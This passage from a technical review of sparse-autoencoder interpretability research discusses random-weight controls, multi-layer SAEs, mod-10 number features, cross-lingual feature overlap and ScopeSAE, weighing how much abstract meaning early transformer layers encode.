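satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. For comparison, the strict single-token features at GPT-2's layer 0 have an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with their token's embedding. A soft-frozen decoder vector could therefore align with a token almost as closely.

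The frozen encoder is a stricter test for labels, because its random weights largely determine which passages activate a feature. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so some random activation patterns are easy to describe, but far from all. The frozen decoder is a weaker test, because its encoder can still learn a sensible pattern for each random direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Words also differ greatly in frequency, so the lack of a feature for a rare word in an early-layer dictionary is little evidence that the model lacks a direction for it.

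The language-model experiments used layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, so none of them tested an early layer. Running the frozen-encoder test at layer 0 would show how many apparently clean token features come from random directions alone.

### One dictionary for all layers

When each layer has its own dictionary, it is hard to tell whether an early feature persists. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training a single SAE on residual stream vectors taken after every block of a model, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. They did not include the bare embedding. Each feature therefore has the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer, and its activations show at which layers it appears.

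Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the model. To test this, they treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and measured its variance. If a feature is active only at layer 1 on one token and only at layer 5 on another, with equal strength, its mean layer over both tokens is 3 and its variance is 4, but its variance on each token alone is zero. If it is equally active at layers 1 and 5 on both tokens, its variance is 4 whether the tokens are taken together or separately.

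Most features were closer to the first example. When Lawson and colleagues combined activity over 10 million tokens, the average variance for one feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features together. On a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its combined variance. A feature is therefore active at different layers on different tokens, but usually at only one layer or a few nearby ones on any given token.

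Early directions are often reused later, but a typical feature doesn't stay active on the same token from the first layer to the last. The information may remain even when the feature is no longer active. The TopK SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features on each token, so a token feature can drop out when newer features become stronger. The model may also rewrite the same information in another direction, which would activate a different feature.

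To allow for such changes of direction, Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment in several Pythia models with the tuned lens, which applies a learned transformation from each layer to the last. Activity on single tokens spread over more layers, as expected. But over many tokens, the variance for one feature fell to about 40% of the total, so the transformation did not simply make features persist.

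Larger Pythia models generally had features spread over more layers, and their residual streams changed less from one layer to the next. The change can also be uneven. In Pythia-410M, reconstruction error changed sharply between the separate SAEs trained at layers 4 and 5.

Lawson and colleagues also trained multi-layer SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same activation rule, number of active features and width relative to the model. More of the features were active only at the first layer in Llama than in the other two models. This is better evidence of a difference between families than a comparison of SAE suites trained with different recipes. However, the Gemma SAE was trained on more text, and the Llama SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9% for GPT-2. Llama may have more first-layer features because it changes its token representations soon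 after the first block. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the second block begins to combine word pieces.

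## Abstract features in the first layers: numbers, translations and paraphrases

Abstract features respond to something that different strings have in common, whereas a feature that joins two word pieces tracks one particular string. In the first layers, the evidence is good for token-category features, which need only the current token, and much weaker for context features.

### Numbers with the same last digit

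One detailed case of token-category features in a first block predates all the open suites. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". In Pythia-1.4B, the head that does this best is in layer 12, and it uses what the first MLP computes for each token.

Gould and colleagues trained a small SAE with 512 features on these MLP outputs. They used only tokens from ordered sequences, mostly the numbers from 0 to 500, plus number words, days, months and the like. For each number, they removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and passed the rest through the layer 12 head and the output table. They defined the most important feature as the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number.

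The most important feature for "13" is usually the same as for "3", "23" and "93". On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same most important feature. Gould and colleagues averaged each of the ten resulting directions over 100 training runs and call them "mod 10" features. When they passed only the feature for 3 through the head, the head favoured numbers ending in 4.

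The mod 10 pattern also appeared without an SAE. A linear probe trained to predict a number's last digit learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the mod 10 features. Among the 16 MLP neurons that matter most for finding the next number, the most common pattern was a spike in activation at every tenth number. The same SAE method produced mod 10 features in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium.

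These are token-category features because the first MLP in Pythia receives no attention output. The token "32" activates the feature for 2 whether it is part of a date or a price. Like other token-category features, they are better evidence of training than single-token features.

### Months, days and letters

If the mod 10 features encode position in a sequence, exchanging one for another should change that position. Let $m(t)$ be the first MLP's output for token $t$, and $f_n$ the feature for last digit $n$. Gould and colleagues computed vectors such as

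$$m(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

and passed them through the layer 12 head. For most sequences, $k$ is the amount of $f_5$ already present, so the calculation replaces it with the same amount of $f_7$. The vector should now act like "seventh", and the head did indeed favour "eighth".

This worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, provided the new digit was larger than the old one. It usually failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head has a general bias towards larger numbers. For example, changing "35" to end in 3 led to "43". The mod 10 features don't account for this bias, so the head must also use other information about numbers.

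Months fit less well than numbers. November is the eleventh month, so January and November should share the feature for 1, but the feature behaves like November only. The feature for 2 behaves like February and not December. For days and letters, the replacement didn't work at all. The probe did better, with 94 of 102 predictions correct for non-digit tokens, but its eight errors included three of the seven days.

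In a separate experiment, Gould and colleagues split each token's vector into a part for its position in the sequence and a part for the sequence itself. They could then combine the position from one token with the sequence from another. This also worked for Roman numerals, which they had left out of training, but "I", "V" and "X" came out as 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet. The position parts of "triangle" and "week" gave 3 and 7.

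But a trained decoder produced these results, and the model itself may not use the combined vectors the same way. When Gould and colleagues passed the Roman numeral combinations through the layer 12 head, only 12.5% led to the correct next item.

The experiment doesn't show how common such features are in a general dictionary, because its 512-feature SAE was trained almost entirely on numbers without surrounding text. Model families may also differ because they tokenize numbers differently. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, so the last digit of "32" is its own token, and a feature for the single token "2" could largely substitute for a mod 10 feature. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3 have single tokens for many multi-digit numbers.

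### One sentence in three languages and two scripts

Researchers can look for context features by comparing translations, which keep a sentence's meaning but change almost all of its tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the active features for 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian across all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other exactly. The study also paired each sentence with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length.

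Karne used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 features and recorded which features were active on the final token of each sentence. If $F$ and $F'$ are the sets of active features for two sentences, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

The last column below converts the average overlap into a number of shared features, assuming that each sentence has 20 active ones.

| Comparison | What changes | Average overlap | Shared features out of 20 |
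|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 | 17 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 15 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 13 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 11 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

The fourth comparison tests for meaning, and the fifth is its baseline. In the fourth, overlap drops over the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. Karne plots the values for the first layers but doesn't state them. The general pattern also appeared in the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, in dictionaries with 262,000 features, and in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

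These results are good evidence that features in the lower-middle layers respond to meaning. They are much less informative about the first layers, where overlap could have simpler causes.

### Full stops, digits and names

Most of the sentences seem to end in a full stop. Of the 20 examples Karne lists in an appendix, 19 do, and the other ends in a full stop and a quotation mark. English and Russian use the same token for a full stop, so any feature that responds to it is active in both versions. After one block, the full stop's embedding is probably still a large part of the vector.

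This could explain the early drop. Overlap would start fairly high because both sentences end in the same token. It would fall as the next blocks added information about the preceding words, which are in different languages, and rise again once the model had computed something closer to a shared meaning. If this is right, the baseline should also start high and then drop, because the unrelated sentences end in full stops too.

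The baseline controls for the full stop. When all the sentences end in the same token, token-category features can't make an English sentence more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence. Any difference between the two comparisons must come from earlier tokens, through attention.

However, information from earlier tokens isn't necessarily about meaning. The paraphrasing instructions required numbers to stay unchanged, so a sentence about the 1960s has the same digits in English and Russian, while an unrelated sentence usually has different ones or none. Quotation marks and brackets are also likely to survive translation. If the first block copies some of this information to the final token, overlap will rise above the baseline even without any feature for meaning. A small effect would be enough, since with 20 active features per sentence, going from five shared features to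 seven raises the overlap from 0.14 to 0.21.

Names are a less likely cause because the Russian versions spell them in Cyrillic, so "Kennedy" and its Russian form have different tokens. The embedding table may still give the two spellings similar vectors, as it may for any common word and its translation. A feature that responds to both spellings would be a token-category feature when it is active on the name itself.

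Karne tested whether token count affected the overlap between the two Serbian scripts and found that it explained only about 3% of the variation. The main results don't include a comparison with unrelated sentences that share the same digits and punctuation, which would show how much of the early overlap comes from those shared characters. A version of Gemma with random weights would be another useful control, because random attention can also copy digits to the final token.

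### What the labels add

Karne also examined the labels of features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Neuronpedia had labels for only four layers, the earliest being layer 16, about a quarter of the way through the model. A language model sorted the labels by whether they described content or something else, such as spelling, formatting or a particular language.

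| Layer | Features with content labels | Share of the dictionary | Active per sentence | Inactive on English paraphrase | Inactive on Serbian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 596 | 3.6% | 3.6 | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 896 | 5.5% | 7.5 | 9.2% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 1,056 | 6.4% | 7.1 | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 946 | 5.8% | 4.6 | 7.3% | 30.1% |

The fourth column is the average number of these features active on both versions of a sentence. It doubles between layers 16 and 31, so features with content labels seem to become more important after the first quarter of the model. At layer 31, each sentence has about 22 active features, so an overlap of 0.5 would mean about 15 shared features, only half of which would have content labels. The rest presumably include features for punctuation and sentence endings.

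Some of the content labels are doubtful too. At layer 16, features with these labels were active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences. Broad topics could explain part of this, since 30% of the sentences are about travel. But a few features that are active on almost every sentence could also raise the figure, and its wide uncertainty range (8% to 32%) suggests that a small number of features strongly affect it.

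Karne also inspected 60 cases, drawn from the four layers, where a feature was active in English and Russian but not in one of the Serbian versions. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the rest, something else must have activated the feature in English and Russian. Counting content labels is therefore not a reliable way to count context features, even at layer 16.

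### Features shared by many languages

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) measured how often each feature was active in each of 15 languages, rather than comparing translations of individual sentences. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They used EleutherAI's dictionaries, which reconstruct MLP outputs and have about 131,000 features per layer, or two million in total.

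To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text examples in at least one language. It then counted for every language in which the share of tokens it was active on was at least half of its highest share in any language. For example, a qualifying feature active on 20% of Spanish tokens, 12% of Portuguese tokens and 3% of tokens in every other language would count as shared by Spanish and Portuguese.

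| Type of feature | Number | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one language | 540 | Middle to late layers |
| Shared by 2 to 8 languages | 503 in both shared groups | Middle to late layers |
| Shared by 9 to 15 languages | | Early to middle layers |

Andrylie and colleagues see this as support for the idea that early layers convert words from different languages into shared meanings, while late layers convert the result back into a particular language. But their selection rule requires a feature to be active in 98% of examples, so it has to respond to something found in almost every text. This excludes most features for meaning, such as a feature for airports or diseases.

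Andrylie and colleagues leave the question of what the shared features represent for later work. The early ones could plausibly represent position or punctuation, which occur in every language, or a broad distinction between content words and function words. Using the same 10% threshold, Sun and colleagues found features for position and for content words among the dense features in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B.

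Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features shared by all 15 languages and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. At the strongest setting they list for this test, perplexity rose by 10% to 26%, depending on the language. Strengthening the features also made predictions worse in every language. This shows that the features have a general role, but removing information about position or punctuation could also make predictions worse in every language, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the features are abstract.

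The language-specific features in early layers are easier to interpret. In one English sentence, those in layers 0 to 2 are mainly active on commas and function words such as "has", "the" and "for". A list of tokens could replace a feature for English function words, though it may sound abstract. In layer 4, one English feature is active on whole phrases, and in layer 15 some are active across almost the entire sentence. Two of the layer 15 features seem to distinguish conversation from formal writing, which requires much more context.

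The 540 language-specific features make up only 0.026% of all features, and the 503 shared ones make up 0.024%. These shares are small mostly because the selection rule is strict. The dictionaries were also trained mainly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian text, so the dictionaries may lack features for the other languages even where the model has them.

### "Semantic" features from shallow layers

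At first sight, *ScopeSAE* contradicts the usual view that features become more abstract with depth. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained one SAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but gave it only one layer's activation vector for each token. They chose the layer whose vector seemed to matter most for predicting the next token. If $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$ and $\mathcal{J}$ is the log-probability of the correct next token, the score is

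$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{J} \cdot h_l$$

This estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the vector were set to zero. The layer with the highest score supplies the training example.

GPT-4o then sorted 100 of the SAE's features into four types. The table shows which layers their strongest examples came from, and the last row shows the distribution for all tokens.

| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
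|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A concept expressed by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context, discourse or relation | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

Concept and context features came mainly from the shallowest layers, while token-level features came from all depths. Zeng and colleagues point out that the layer most relevant to a prediction isn't necessarily the one that represents a concept most strongly. The table therefore doesn't show how common each type is at a given layer.

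The types also don't match the distinction between token-category and context features. One "concept" feature responds to "impose", "imposes" and "enforce", and another to "positive", "negative" and "adverse". Both could be token-category features, as could a "context" feature for "but", "however" and "yet". A feature for comparisons responds to "than" and "compared", but also to "above" and "over", which have other meanings, so it may need some context.

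One of the "token-level" features, with examples from layers 10 and 11, is active on day numbers within dates, as in "Apr 24, 2014". If it is inactive on "24" elsewhere, it depends on neighbouring tokens and is less of a token-category feature than the one for "but" and "however". The examples fit the usual view much better when sorted by how much context the features need. Features that need only the current token can come from shallow layers, and those that need more text can come from deeper ones. This interpretation rests on a few examples, not a new count.

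The sample for the context type is also very small. In a check on 100 features, GPT-4o assigned six to this type and human annotators assigned eight. The 75.7% figure probably depends on a similar number of features. For most features, all the strongest examples also come from a single layer, so moving one feature to another layer could change the percentages considerably.

### How many abstract features there are

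The studies produce very different numbers, mainly because they count different things:

| Study | Layers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B | Features with content labels, active in English and Russian | 3.6% of the dictionary |
| Andrylie and colleagues | All layers of Llama 3.2 1B | Very frequent features shared by at least two languages | 0.024% of all features |
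| Zeng and colleagues | Layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Concept and context features | 44% to 50% of a sample that excludes weakly active features |

None of these reliably estimates the share of abstract features in layers 0 to 2. Other measures don't either. The complexity ratings for GPT-2 features cover only layer 8, and token distribution entropy can't separate token-category features from context features.

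The number of context features is certain only for the bare embedding, where it is zero. For Bloom's layer 0 dictionary for GPT-2, subtracting the positional and single-token features gives a rough limit on what else is there. About 19,700 of its features are ever active, and about 50 of these are positional. Cho and colleagues counted 12,847 features across all twelve layers that pass the loosest single-token rules they tried, so layer 0 has at most that many. This leaves at least 6,800 features, about a third of those ever active, that are something else or fail the rules for another reason. They probably include token-category features, mixtures of unrelated tokens, and features that respond almost equally to several forms of one word.

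Later sites still need a token-replacement test, like that of Gao and colleagues, on a random sample of features from each layer. For features that depend on earlier words, paraphrases and translations can then help show whether they respond to a phrase or a meaning.

Zeng and colleagues have already trained suitable dictionaries for one model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. As a comparison for ScopeSAE, they trained a separate TopK SAE at each of 16 layers, with the same number of features and the same training text. At layer 0, 2,815 features passed their filter for strong, repeated activity, with 3,013 at layer 1, 2,904 at layer 2 and a peak of 3,135 at layer 6. The first layers therefore have almost as many of these features as the middle ones, but Zeng and colleagues do not break down the first layers' features by type.
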